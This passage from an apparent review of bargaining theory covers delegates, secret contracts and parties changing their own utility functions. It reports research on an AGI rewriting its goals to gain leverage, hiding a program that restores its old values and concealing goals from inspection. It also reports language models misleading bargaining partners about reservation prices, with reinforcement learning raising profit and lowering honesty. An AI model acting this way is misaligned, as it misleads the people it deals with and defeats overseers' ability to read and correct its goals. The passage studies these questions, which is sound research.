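Beyond public goods, the extent of this harm depends on what else the delegates influence. In *Bilateral Delegation, Wage Bargaining, and Innovation* (Mukherjee and Saha, 2024), a firm invests in its workers' productivity before it negotiates wages with a union. If both sides use delegates with incentive pay, profits and investment rise, but the union's utility falls. The union does better by letting only the firm delegate, which can leave both sides better off. A delegate's effect on investment can therefore matter more than the share it wins.

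More flexible contracts could also prevent the damage. Segendorff reports a theorem by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) that, if principals can choose from a broad enough class of contracts, they can make any cooperative outcome of the original bargaining the only equilibrium. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* classes this as a partial folk theorem for one-shot games played through delegates. (A folk theorem shows that a game can support a wide range of outcomes, including efficient ones.) Suppose each principal pays a delegate only for signing a particular efficient agreement. If both contracts name the same agreement, neither delegate has a reason to sign anything else, and neither principal can gain by changing only their own contract. But the principals must first settle on which agreement to name, and that is much of what the bargaining was supposed to decide.

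### Secret contracts and private changes

All these advantages depend on the opponent seeing the delegate's incentives. Suppose a principal announces that her delegate will get a bonus of 0.04 if the talks fail, but keeps the contract secret. She could say this without having signed such a contract, so the opponent has no more reason to believe it than any other claim about preferences.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked when a secret contract can still commit a principal. Such a contract can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. The principal then needs particular contract terms to motivate the agent or share risk,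 and those terms may also make the agent a tougher bargainer. An opponent who has not read the contract can infer that it probably contains them. A secret contract can therefore commit the principal through incentives that the principal would have wanted anyway, but not through a bonus meant only to impress the opponent.

*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the question to games with successive moves in which both players can sign secret contracts. These contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, including outcomes that depend on threats the players would not carry out in person. So secret contracts can matter, but with so many possible outcomes it is hard to say whom they would help. In an ultimatum experiment reported in *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), unobserved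 delegation reduced the responder's share.

The principal and delegate may renegotiate their contract even after the opponent has read it. In the example with a bonus of 0.04, suppose the opponent offers only 0.35 and will not go higher. The delegate would rather refuse and collect the bonus. Without a deal, the principal would get nothing and owe the delegate 0.04. The principal would therefore rather pay the delegate slightly more than 0.04 to accept the offer, and keep about 0.31. Both gain from this change. An opponent who expects it can ignore the bonus, and the share returns to one half, because the bonus only moves money between principal and delegate, and their combined payoff is still zero if the talks fail.

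Schelling had noticed the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for 16,000 dollars otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. He observed that a contractual commitment of this kind mostly changes who has to take part in the negotiation. It works better if the extra people are hard to reach, so a buyer might place bets with many of them. He also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and would stay in business only by never renegotiating, so their reputation would be worth more to them than any single payment to give way.

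The principal benefits from a private right to cancel the bonus only if the opponent doesn't suspect that she has it. Once the opponent does, she loses the contract's advantage even if she doesn't intend to change it. To keep that advantage, she would have to show that she can't change the contract, for example by making any amendment public or by requiring the consent of someone with no stake in the deal.

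The delegate also has to be cheap. A principal that would get $\pi$ from disagreement gets $(1+\pi)/2$ by bargaining in person, which leaves the opponent $(1-\pi)/2$. No tactic could add more than this remainder, so Kirstein's principal hires a delegate only if the delegate could earn less than that elsewhere. If $\pi$ is 0.6, a delegate who could earn 0.2 elsewhere is already too expensive. The limit is tighter with less extreme contracts. When disagreement is worth nothing to the principal and $b/s$ is 0.4, the delegate wins 0.7 of the unit, and the principal gains only if the commission is below about 29%. A principal that changed its own values before the talks would save this fee.

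### Delegates with uncertain preferences

A delegate can help even if they are no tougher on average than the principal. Konrad and Thum (2020), in *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, studied a seller and a buyer who know each other's valuations but may appoint delegates whose preferences are hard to infer. The seller's side makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the model differs from Nash's. The buyer can use such a delegate to exploit the seller's wish to avoid an offer that might be rejected.

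Suppose an asset is worth nothing to the seller and 1 to the buyer. If they deal in person, the seller asks for a price of 1 and takes the whole surplus. Now let the buyer send a delegate who is equally likely to be willing to pay $1 - a$ or $1 + a$. The seller can ask for $1 - a$ and be sure of a sale, or ask for $1 + a$ and sell half the time. The safe price is at least as good if

$$1 - a \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a),$$

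which means that $a$ can be at most 1/3. The buyer's best choice is the most uncertain delegate who still gets the safe offer, with $a = 1/3$. The price falls to 2/3 and the buyer gains a third of the surplus. With a less predictable delegate, the seller would gamble on a price above 1, and the buyer would lose money whenever the delegate accepted.

The seller can use the same tactic. Suppose the seller's delegate is equally likely to want at least 0.2 or to be willing to sell at a loss of 0.2. The first type has less to lose from a failed sale, so it is more willing to gamble. To keep getting the safe offer from both types, the buyer has to reduce $a$ to about 0.27, and the price rises to 0.73. Konrad and Thum find many efficient equilibria in which the sale is certain and the buyer does better than without delegates. As Lamprecht and Thum explain, they also find other equilibria in which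 one type of seller's delegate asks for a safe price and the other for a risky one, so the talks sometimes fail.

Lamprecht and Thum apply the idea to negotiations over a public good, where a delegate's private political costs are hard to observe. The receiver of the offer again gains from a delegate whose costs are uncertain. The talks never fail in equilibrium, but the proposer has to compensate for political costs that may not exist, and so proposes less of the public good than would be best for the two sides together. If both sides appoint such delegates, total welfare is at least as high as when only the receiver does, because the proposer's uncertainty can lead the receiver to choose a more predictable delegate.

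A politician with a long voting record would be a poor choice for this purpose, since the other side can guess what the politician will accept. Lamprecht and Thum suggest a newcomer, and note that the principal may then have to do without an experienced negotiator.

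## Changing one's own values before a bargain

Delegates cost money, and a principal can release a delegate from a tough contract when the talks go badly. A party that changes its own values avoids both problems, because it hires nobody and has no principal who would settle for less. But it has to keep its new values after the bargain.

### Why a party might change its values

The argument for making such a change has four steps.

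1. The outcome depends on the utility functions the parties have when they bargain.
2. A party can alter its own utility function, or build a successor that has a different one.
3. When it decides whether to do this, it judges the likely result by its present values.
4. It may therefore expect to gain, by its present values, from replacing them.

But if a party changes its values in secret, the other side offers the same terms as before, and the party may turn down a deal it would once have accepted.

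Parties also differ in how freely they can choose their values. People can sometimes train themselves to mind something less, like Schelling's buyer with his long commute, but they can't pick a utility function at will. A computer program might edit its own code or write another program to replace it. But the forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* explains that a program can't fully understand a successor as powerful and complex as itself, just as it can't fully understand a stranger it is trying to cooperate with. A program that tried only to make itself less risk-averse might therefore produce a successor that differed from it in other ways too.

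An agent that judges the result by its present values usually has reason not to change them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent has a reason to preserve its goals, since a future self that shares them is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and evaluates the future by its current utility function. Such an agent would still change its values before a bargain if, by its current utility function, the better terms outweighed the loss from later pursuing different goals.

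That loss can be large. Suppose the party with square-root utility from the earlier examples makes itself risk-neutral and so wins half the unit instead of a third. Someone then offers to exchange its half for a coin toss between nothing and slightly more than a whole unit, and the party accepts because the toss gives more on average. By its original values, the toss is worse than the certain third it would have won without changing.

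A principal could dismiss a risk-neutral delegate before the second offer arrived. A party that changes itself could instead keep the change narrow, for example by becoming risk-neutral only about shares in this one bargain. But the narrower the change, the more it resembles an ordinary commitment, such as the house buyer's bet. An agent that could bind its future actions directly, and prove that it had done so, would have little need to change its values.

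### A machine that rewrites its goals

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) apply the argument to an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They start from Omohundro's suggestion that such a machine might make itself want revenge, even when taking it would set back its other goals, and reveal this to deter attackers. They hold that a rational machine should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. They expect such changes mainly when the machine cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its utility function.

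Miller and colleagues argue that a machine can serve its original goals by changing them, because others respond to the change itself. This answers the objection that the machine could keep its old goals and act as its new self would, since it would already have reason to take any actions that served the old goals better. In one of their examples, the machine promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. After she has been nice, giving her the reward would only use up the machine's resources, so she doesn't believe the promise. If the machine visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, she does believe it, and the machine does better by its original goals even after giving her the reward.

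In another example, the new goal conflicts with the old one. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies later, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, and the total number of paperclips rises.

Miller and colleagues illustrate negotiation with two parties dividing 100 dollars, who both get nothing if they disagree. If one party would suffer enormous disutility from getting less than 80 dollars, the other will probably give it at least 80. If both parties have this utility function, both get nothing.

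The example works only if the disutility comes from accepting a poor deal. A party that hated every outcome in which it had less than 80 dollars would also hate disagreement, which leaves it with nothing. It would then accept 50 dollars from an opponent who refused to go higher. Under the Nash solution with lotteries, a risk-neutral opponent would still expect 50 dollars because of the midpoint guarantee. The changed party would get 80 dollars with a probability of about 5/8 and nothing otherwise, so it would also average 50 dollars and gain no money from the change. If it instead has a strong enough preference for disagreement over any deal below 80 dollars, the Nash solution gives it 80 dollars for certain.

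The table shows what the two parties get in dollars if each can acquire this aversion to poor deals.

| | Second party keeps its values | Second party changes |
|---|---|---|
| First party keeps its values | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| First party changes | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Miller and colleagues do not predict how a machine would change its values before negotiating, because they do not know what negotiations it would face or what it would learn about them. But they expect its intelligence to affect its goals, since a smarter machine would understand game theory better. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues see the effect of intelligence on goals as a counterexample to a strong version of the thesis, in which such combinations are possible in any given environment. They accept a weak version,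 in which each combination is possible in some environment. The title and abstract of their January 2020 draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, do not distinguish between the two versions.

Miller and colleagues' narrower claim seems right if their premises hold. A defender of goal preservation could accept it and still doubt that the conditions are common, since the machine must be weak enough to need others' goodwill, and others must be able to read its goals well enough to grant it. Miller and colleagues add that their analysis does not weaken the arguments that such machines would be dangerous.

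### When the demand is sincere

The payoffs in the table have the same structure as those from the forcing lie, and each party again wants to move first. But a party that has only lied can still back down. If both parties have falsely claimed they would reject anything under 80 dollars, both still prefer an equal split to nothing, and either can admit this before the talks end.

If both parties have really changed their values, they prefer no deal to 50 dollars each and would refuse a mediator who proposed that split. Neither wants its old values back, because it foresees that with them it would accept less than 80 dollars, which it now considers worse than no deal. By its original values, each party has lost 50 dollars by refusing the split.

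The usual ways of exposing a liar also fail against a party that has actually changed its values. It will reject a final offer that a liar would want to accept, and inspecting its mind only confirms that its demand is sincere. Inspection may even encourage the change, because a party that expects to be caught lying can instead adopt the values it would have faked, and the inspection will then verify them.

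Miller and colleagues describe several ways to provide this proof. A machine could show its code, or submit the code to a program that reveals only the utility function. Its actions would also reveal some of its goals unless it used substantial resources to disguise them.

However, remaining able to conceal information can be an advantage. In another of their examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they are unsure they only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the machine can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one, and attackers destroy the castle half the time. If everyone knows that it can lie, attackers stay unsure and raid the fields every time, which may do less damage on average. A negotiator who can't conceal anything faces a similar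 risk, since refusing to answer a question can reveal the answer.

### Changing back, and changing again

A party could try to get the better terms and then restore its old values. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine might hide a program near its code that would restore them after a while. The restoration would have to be involuntary, because the changed machine would no longer want its old values back. It would also spend resources searching for any such program left by its past self. Other parties would suspect a hidden program too, and would trust the change less.

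A machine that can rewrite its own values also has less to lose by publicly breaking a promise, because it can afterwards make itself trustworthy and find new partners. Others therefore have less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation.

One change can also lead to another that the original agent would have hated. In Miller and colleagues' example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and each adopt a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless both adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the allies' shared utility function, war is worth 10 and giving in is worth 15, so both give in. The former paperclip maximizer ends up opposed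 to paperclips after two voluntary changes.

The agent could have protected itself by including, in the first change, a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goals. Miller and colleagues think machines might do this routinely. But the protection must not leave an easy way back to the old goals, because the thumbtack maximizer would not trust a partner that could easily erase its own fondness for thumbtacks.

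### Parts of a single agent

A person or a program with several goals may have to settle conflicts among its own parts. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, argues for a way of combining utility functions that can also be applied to such parts. It maximizes the weighted geometric mean

$$u_1^{p_1}u_2^{p_2}\cdots u_n^{p_n},$$

where the weights add up to 1 and each utility is measured from that party's own zero point. This is the Nash solution with unequal weights.

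Garrabrant imagines someone who doesn't know which of the parties they will turn out to be. A utilitarian in this position would maximize the average utility, and an egalitarian would maximize the lowest. Both need to know how one party's unit of utility compares with another's, and a bad choice of units has absurd results. For example, a utilitarian might give nearly everything to a Cookie Monster who gets an enormous number of units from each cookie. Garrabrant proves that there is always a choice of units under which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree, and that they then agree on the Nash solution. The proof assumes that lotteries are allowed and that everyone can get more than zero utility at once.

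The earlier division between a risk-neutral party and one with square-root utility illustrates the proof. If we scale both utilities to equal 1 when the risk-neutral party gets 2/3, that party's utility from a share $x$ is $1.5x$, and the other's is $\sqrt{3(1-x)}$. Both the average and the smaller of these utilities are largest at $x = 2/3$.

In an example from the same series of posts, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. If each part's utility equals its share of the person's time, the weighted geometric mean is largest when saving the world gets two thirds of the time. The part that wants to save the world gets no extra time by considering its goal vastly more important, because rescaling its utility doesn't change the Nash solution.

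A part can change its share of the time by changing the curvature of its utility function. If the part that plays games had square-root utility, it would get only a fifth of the time, so it would gain by becoming risk-neutral. It would gain more by coming to regard anything less than half the time as worse than disagreement, because the Nash bargaining solution would then give it two thirds.

In a longer version of the example, the person might be in any of five worlds. An hour spent on saving the world does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. If the part that plays games cares only about its total playing time across the five worlds, the person spends all their time playing games in worlds 1 and 2 and all their time trying to save the world in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

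The example then replaces this part with five smaller ones, each with a fifth of its weight and an interest in only one world. The person now plays games all the time in world 1, half the time in world 2, a third of the time in world 3, and so on. Average playing time across the five worlds rises from 40% to about 46%. Together, the five parts act like a single part that is averse to the risk of ending up in a world without games. Risk aversion helped the contractor in an earlier example for a similar reason, since in both cases the agreement itself carries a risk.

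Garrabrant takes the parties and their utilities as given. He notes that the zero points matter and suggests that they might represent a default world in which everyone can do at least that well. *unpacking geometric rationality* points out that the method assumes each agent's alternative to an agreement is worth zero. One can infer from bargaining theory that a part would gain by changing its risk attitude, rejecting more deals or caring about each world separately, though these sources don't claim this. The inference also assumes that the part can change itself, which is easier to imagine for a company department or a separate module of a program than for someone's wish to play games.

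The result can change even if none of the parts do. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Charlie Steiner objected that people don't have utility functions, and that assigning them is a modelling choice with no neutral starting point. If he is right, whoever decides how to describe the parts also has some control over the outcome.

### Preferences that spread because they pay

Bargaining can favour certain values even if nobody chooses them strategically. Suppose people meet at random to divide 100 dollars, and some of them sincerely reject any deal that gives them less than 80. While such people are rare, they do better than everyone else, and their numbers grow as others imitate them or drop out. Once they are common, they do worse, because they often meet each other and get nothing. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the two types do equally well when 60% of people reject deals below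 80. Everyone then earns 32 dollars on average, compared with 50 if nobody rejected such deals.

Miller and colleagues also mention that aggressive and passive utility functions could coexist in this way, but they describe a harsher possibility too, in which many machines with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive and don't coordinate to limit the competition. If the slightest disadvantage is fatal, each machine must devote more and more of its utility function to influencing others, until almost nothing remains of its original goals. The machines might agree on a limit, but each could gain by secretly exceeding it. Miller and colleagues say that machines could converge on a single utility function, but they don't predict it.

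Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that in almost every game, and for almost any way a player's preferences might depart from its real payoffs, some amount of distortion raises those payoffs because opponents respond to it. Selection for high payoffs therefore doesn't produce players who simply maximize their payoffs. They also found that payoff maximizers need not take over when opponents observe preferences imperfectly.

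Steffen Huck, Georg Kirchsteiger and Jörg Oechssler used this idea in 2005 to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. In their model, evolution favours this tendency because it improves the owner's bargaining position.

The Nash solution shows how this could work. Suppose an object is really worth 10 dollars to its owner, and buyers' values are spread evenly between 10 and 20 dollars. If everyone is risk-neutral, the price is halfway between the two parties' values, and the owner gains 2.50 dollars on average. Now let attachment raise the owner's value by $e$, which buyers can see. The price rises by $e/2$, but there is no sale if the buyer's value is below $10 + e$. Measured by the object's real worth, the owner's average gain is

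$$\frac{50 + 10e - 1.5e^2}{20}.$$

The owner's average gain peaks at 3.33 dollars, when the attachment is also about 3.33 dollars, although a third of the worthwhile sales then fail. If selection also makes buyers attached to their money, both attachments settle at 2.50 dollars. Half of the worthwhile sales then fail, and each side gains about 1.88 dollars on average, less than if neither had become attached.

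In these models, a preference spreads if the people who have it earn more, without anyone giving up old values for new ones. The models measure success by real payoffs throughout, including payoffs outside bargaining, where people who are too attached to their possessions might make bad decisions and earn less.

### Bargaining with the original values

A possible remedy is for the other side to ignore the change. It would bargain with a changed party as if that party still had its original utility function, and with a successor as if the successor had its maker's. In the division of 100 dollars, it would offer 50 to a party that now rejects anything below 80. A party that foresaw this would have no reason to change.

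The remedy works only as a deterrent. If the party has already changed, it refuses the 50 dollars and both sides get nothing, although the opponent could have had 20 by giving in. The opponent therefore needs a commitment that the party knows about before deciding whether to change. A milder policy is to accept the demand for 80 dollars with a probability just below 5/8. The changed party then gets slightly less than 50 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral party still doesn't gain by changing. The opponent expects about 12.50 dollars instead of nothing.

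The opponent also has to know the party's original values, which requires access to its history as well as its present mind. For a successor, this includes the history of whoever made it. Two programs might be able to learn each other's original values if they have complete records of each other's earlier versions. If the records have gaps, a party can change its values during one without being seen. Comparing its present behaviour with its behaviour when it was less capable may not show whether its values have changed, because a sincere change can look the same as an improved ability to hide the old values.

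Even with complete records, the parties have to agree on which values count as original. A successor's maker may itself be a successor, or may have changed its own values with this bargain in mind. The revelation principle is of only limited help here, because a party's best change often depends on what the other party does.

The remedy can also penalise people who change their minds for reasons unrelated to bargaining. Suppose party 1 in the wheat and rice example used to value the wheat at 0.8 and the rice at 0.2, but now values them the other way round. If the other side applies the Nash solution to party 1's old values, party 1 gets all the wheat, which it now values at only 0.2. It would have valued half of each good at 0.5. To avoid this, the other side would have to find out why party 1's values changed, which is harder than finding out that they changed.

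Some deliberate changes to one's values are useful too. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent unable to rank some of its options can adopt more complete preferences and do strictly better even by its original preferences. The machine that made itself dislike breaking promises helped both itself and Alice. If Alice treated it as if it still had its original values, she would not believe its promise, and both would lose the benefit of the change.

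## What experiments with people and language models show

A bargainer can gain by misreporting preferences, appointing a delegate or changing their own values only if negotiations respond to the parties' utility functions. Experimenters have tested this by pairing people who differ in their attitudes to risk. Other experiments test whether people misstate their preferences when they can gain by it, and whether using delegates changes the division. No published experiment seems to have had people report whole utility functions to an arbitrator who applies the Nash solution, so the evidence on the distortion game is indirect.

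### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Nobody can observe a person's utility function, so an experimenter who sees an unequal division can't easily tell whether it is the Nash solution. In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem by having people bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. Roth (1986) explains the method in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*. Each bargainer can win only a large prize or a small one, and gets the small one if there is no agreement. Someone with 70% of the tickets has a 70% chance of the large prize. If we set the utility of the small prize at 0 and the large one at 1, expected utility equals the share of tickets. Risk aversion has no effect, because it matters only in choices among three or more outcomes.

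The Nash solution for this game splits the tickets equally, whatever the prizes are worth, because a bigger prize changes only the unit of utility. Agreements clustered closely around 50% when the prizes were equal or when the bargainers knew only their own prize. When the prizes differed and both bargainers knew it, many pairs instead equalised their expected winnings, which gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize.

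Roth and Keith Murnighan examined this in 1982 with one player who could win 20 dollars and another who could win 5. An equal split of the tickets is worth 10 dollars on average to the first player and 2.50 to the second. If the first player takes 20% of the tickets, each expects 4 dollars. When the 5-dollar player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around both divisions. Otherwise they clustered only around the equal split. Players with the small prize got better terms when they knew both prizes, but they reached fewer agreements, so on average they earned no more.

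Talks failed most often, in 33% of cases, when only the 5-dollar player knew both prizes and did not know that the other player lacked this information. The 20-dollar player might honestly doubt that the other's prize was so small, and the 5-dollar player could not tell this doubt from a bargaining ploy.

These results suggest that a player in these games might have gained by claiming that a large prize was small, a lie that would gain nothing under the Nash solution. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) also found systematic violations of scale invariance when bargainers had only partial information.

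### Measured attitudes to risk

*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker 1985; journal version 1988) tested whether risk aversion changes the agreement. The researchers first asked people to make risky choices, typically between a certain $5 and a lottery with prizes of $16 and $4. They then paired more risk-averse people with less risk-averse ones.

The pairs again bargained over lottery tickets, but disagreement now paid a third amount. In one game this amount was more than the small prize, so a player who accepted an agreement could end up with less than disagreement would have paid. In the other game it was less than the small prize. The theory predicts that the more risk-averse player will get better terms in the first game than in the second.

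To see why, suppose both players can win 16 or 4 dollars, and set the utilities of these prizes at 1 and 0. If disagreement is worth $d_1$ to the first player and $d_2$ to the second, the Nash solution gives the first player a share of the tickets equal to

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + d_1 - d_2).$$

Suppose the first player has square-root utility for money and the second is risk-neutral. If disagreement pays 8 dollars, it is worth 0.41 to the first player and 0.33 to the second, so the risk-averse player gets 54% of the tickets. If disagreement pays 2 dollars, it is worth -0.29 to the first player and -0.17 to the second, so the risk-averse player gets 44%. Risk attitudes affect this game only through the value of disagreement, because expected utility increases linearly with the number of tickets.

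The agreements in the three experiments differed in the predicted direction, but Murnighan and colleagues describe the support for the theory as modest. They found that at these stakes risk aversion could matter less than focal points, which are divisions that stand out as natural places to settle. In the earlier game with prizes of 20 and 5 dollars, the two focal points were 30 percentage points apart. Roth leaves open whether risk aversion would matter more with larger prizes.

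If opponents hardly respond to a bargainer's real risk aversion, the bargainer can't gain much by appearing less risk-averse. This limit doesn't apply when an arbitrator calculates the Nash solution from the parties' reports, because the calculation gives risk aversion its full effect and doesn't take focal points into account.

In a later experiment, *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014), people negotiated a fixed payment to one player, while the other received whatever remained of a random sum. The players exposed to the risk could gain from it, as Roth and Rothblum's theory allows, but the less risk-averse among them gained more. If we count gains in money, the second result fits the theory less well, because the risk-averse contractor in the earlier example got a higher fee than the risk-neutral one. Disagreements were also more frequent when the sum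 was risky.

### Reporting a false reservation price

The trade that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed is close to a distortion game. A buyer and a seller each name a price in secret, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Each in effect reports a reservation price, the price at which a party is indifferent between trading and not trading. Misreporting it misstates the value of disagreement. The game does not test whether people would lie about the curvature of their utility functions.

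Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, compared three versions of this game. The seller's cost was between 0 and 100 and the buyer's value between 0 and 200. In the ordinary version, both sides have reason to exaggerate. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for about 77. When people played this version, sellers asked for more than five units above their cost in 81% of cases, and buyers bid more than five units below their value in 68%.

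In the other two versions, the experimenter paid each side a bonus equal to half the gap between the two offers. Suppose the buyer's value is 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If both are honest, they trade at 60, and each earns 20 from the trade and 20 from the bonus. If the buyer bids 60 instead, she earns 30 from the trade but only 10 from the bonus, so her total is still 40. If she bids below 40, she loses the deal. Her bid affects her earnings only by determining whether she trades, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

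People in an earlier experiment had kept exaggerating despite the bonus, perhaps because they did not understand it. Parco and Murphy therefore rewrote the instructions to make clear that a player's offer would not affect what that player earned from a trade. Forty students then played 50 rounds each with changing partners.

| Share of offers | Buyers, no bonus | Buyers, clearer bonus | Sellers, no bonus | Sellers, clearer bonus |
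|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly honest | 9.7% | 30.9% | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| Exaggerated by more than five units | 67.9% | 44.9% | 81.2% | 40.5% |

Offers became more honest with practice, but the players still missed about 11% of the worthwhile trades. Three sellers, however, often offered to sell below cost, apparently to invite buyers to join them in collecting larger bonuses at the experimenter's expense.

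People therefore seem to notice more readily when exaggeration can help them than when it can't. This is a problem for an arbitrator who adopts a strategy-proof rule and expects honest reports. People may find it hard to recognise that honesty is the best choice under such a rule, because an honest buyer can earn nothing if the seller asks too much, while a buyer who underbids can do very well if the seller asks for little. People might be more honest when they only have to accept or refuse a fixed price.

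Misreporting tastes can do less damage. The Adjusted Winner rule divides goods between two people according to how much each claims to value every item. In a laboratory test with two goods, players who knew they preferred different goods greatly misstated their values, yet the divisions were close to efficient, much as in Sobel's equilibria with linear reports.

Lies about risk aversion are harder to study because the experimenter has to know a person's true utility function. A lottery could induce a known one. Two people would divide one unit, and each person's chance of winning a prize would be the square root of their share. Someone who wanted the prize should then bargain as if they had square-root utility, and the experimenter could check whether they reported linear utility instead. This test would depend on how well such methods work, which Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008) examine in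 *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*.

### Delegates in the laboratory

Delegation experiments have mostly used games other than Nash's. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division, and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers got a larger share when they acted through a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. Perhaps responders are less willing to punish a proposer for an unfair offer that someone else made. The delegate did not help proposers commit to an offer, since their offers are final even without one.

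Responders who delegated unobserved received a smaller share, which Fershtman and Gneezy attribute to proposers' belief that a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Schelling had warned about agents who really are too eager to settle, but in this explanation the responder loses even if the proposer only suspects that the agent is.

The experiment shows that delegates can change how money is divided, but it gives little evidence about the Nash solution. In that solution, a delegate helps by having a different utility function or a better alternative to agreement. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept almost any positive offer, whether it came from the proposer or a delegate, so the proposer's gain must have come from something else, such as people's views of fairness and blame.

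*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested more directly whether principals choose delegates as theory predicts. In the experiment, the owners of two competing firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. The theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, because a manager who sells aggressively should lead the rival firm to produce less. Owners rarely chose it. Their choice made sense, because a tough delegate is valuable only if the other side gives way, and managers with different contracts did not respond to each other as the theory assumes.

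People also lie about having delegated a decision. *Lying about Delegation* reports an ultimatum experiment in which proposers could let a third party decide, or decide themselves and blame the third party. The responder could not check who had decided, and some proposers falsely claimed to have delegated.

### Language models bargaining over a price

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same language model bargain as buyer and seller of a cheap product, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's reservation price was always higher than the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price. They traded at the midpoint between the two prices once the buyer's price reached the seller's.

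The researchers varied which side knew the other's reservation price. They tested five models in 320 negotiations each: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba. Payoffs were linear in the price, so this experiment also tests lies about the value of disagreement, not about risk aversion.

When both sides knew both reservation prices, the models settled close to the Nash solution, which is halfway between the two prices. Theory predicts that if only one side knows the other's reservation price, the informed side will get most of the gain, but the uninformed side did better with every model.

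| Model | Buyer's share when both know | Buyer's share when only the seller knows | Seller's share when only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

The informed side tried to mislead the other. GPT-5.2 also served as a judge and rated each informed bargainer's honesty about its own reservation price from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, the average ratings were between 1.01 and 1.26. In one negotiation, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a seller with a reservation price of $1.29, called $1.95 a fair price.

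Miceli-Barone and colleagues offer two explanations for the prices. The more convincing one is that the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side moved towards them, while the informed side's misleading claims were not credible enough to shift the price. The uninformed side could ignore those claims, but an arbitrator applying the Nash solution would have had to use them. The other explanation, the uninformed side's trust, can't be right, because the uninformed side came out ahead.

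The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the model's share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. Training the model as a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain against an untrained seller in the training conditions. Its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training it as a seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the gain, depending on the training method, and reduced its honesty score by up to 0.72.

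With the method that raised the price by 47%, the average price exceeded the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money. A party in Nash's model would have refused such a deal, so part of the trained seller's success came from facing a weak opponent. The trained model's messages also stayed bland while its offers became more extreme, which makes it hard to tell how much the dishonesty contributed to its profit.

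Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that more profitable bargaining is associated with more deception. The training results give some support to this, but the comparison among the five original models does not, because when two copies of one model split the gain, their average share is close to half however honest they are.

When a single model learned both roles by bargaining against itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour in most conditions. The model became less honest as a seller and closed fewer deals. When only one side was informed, combined earnings fell by up to 14% of the available gain.
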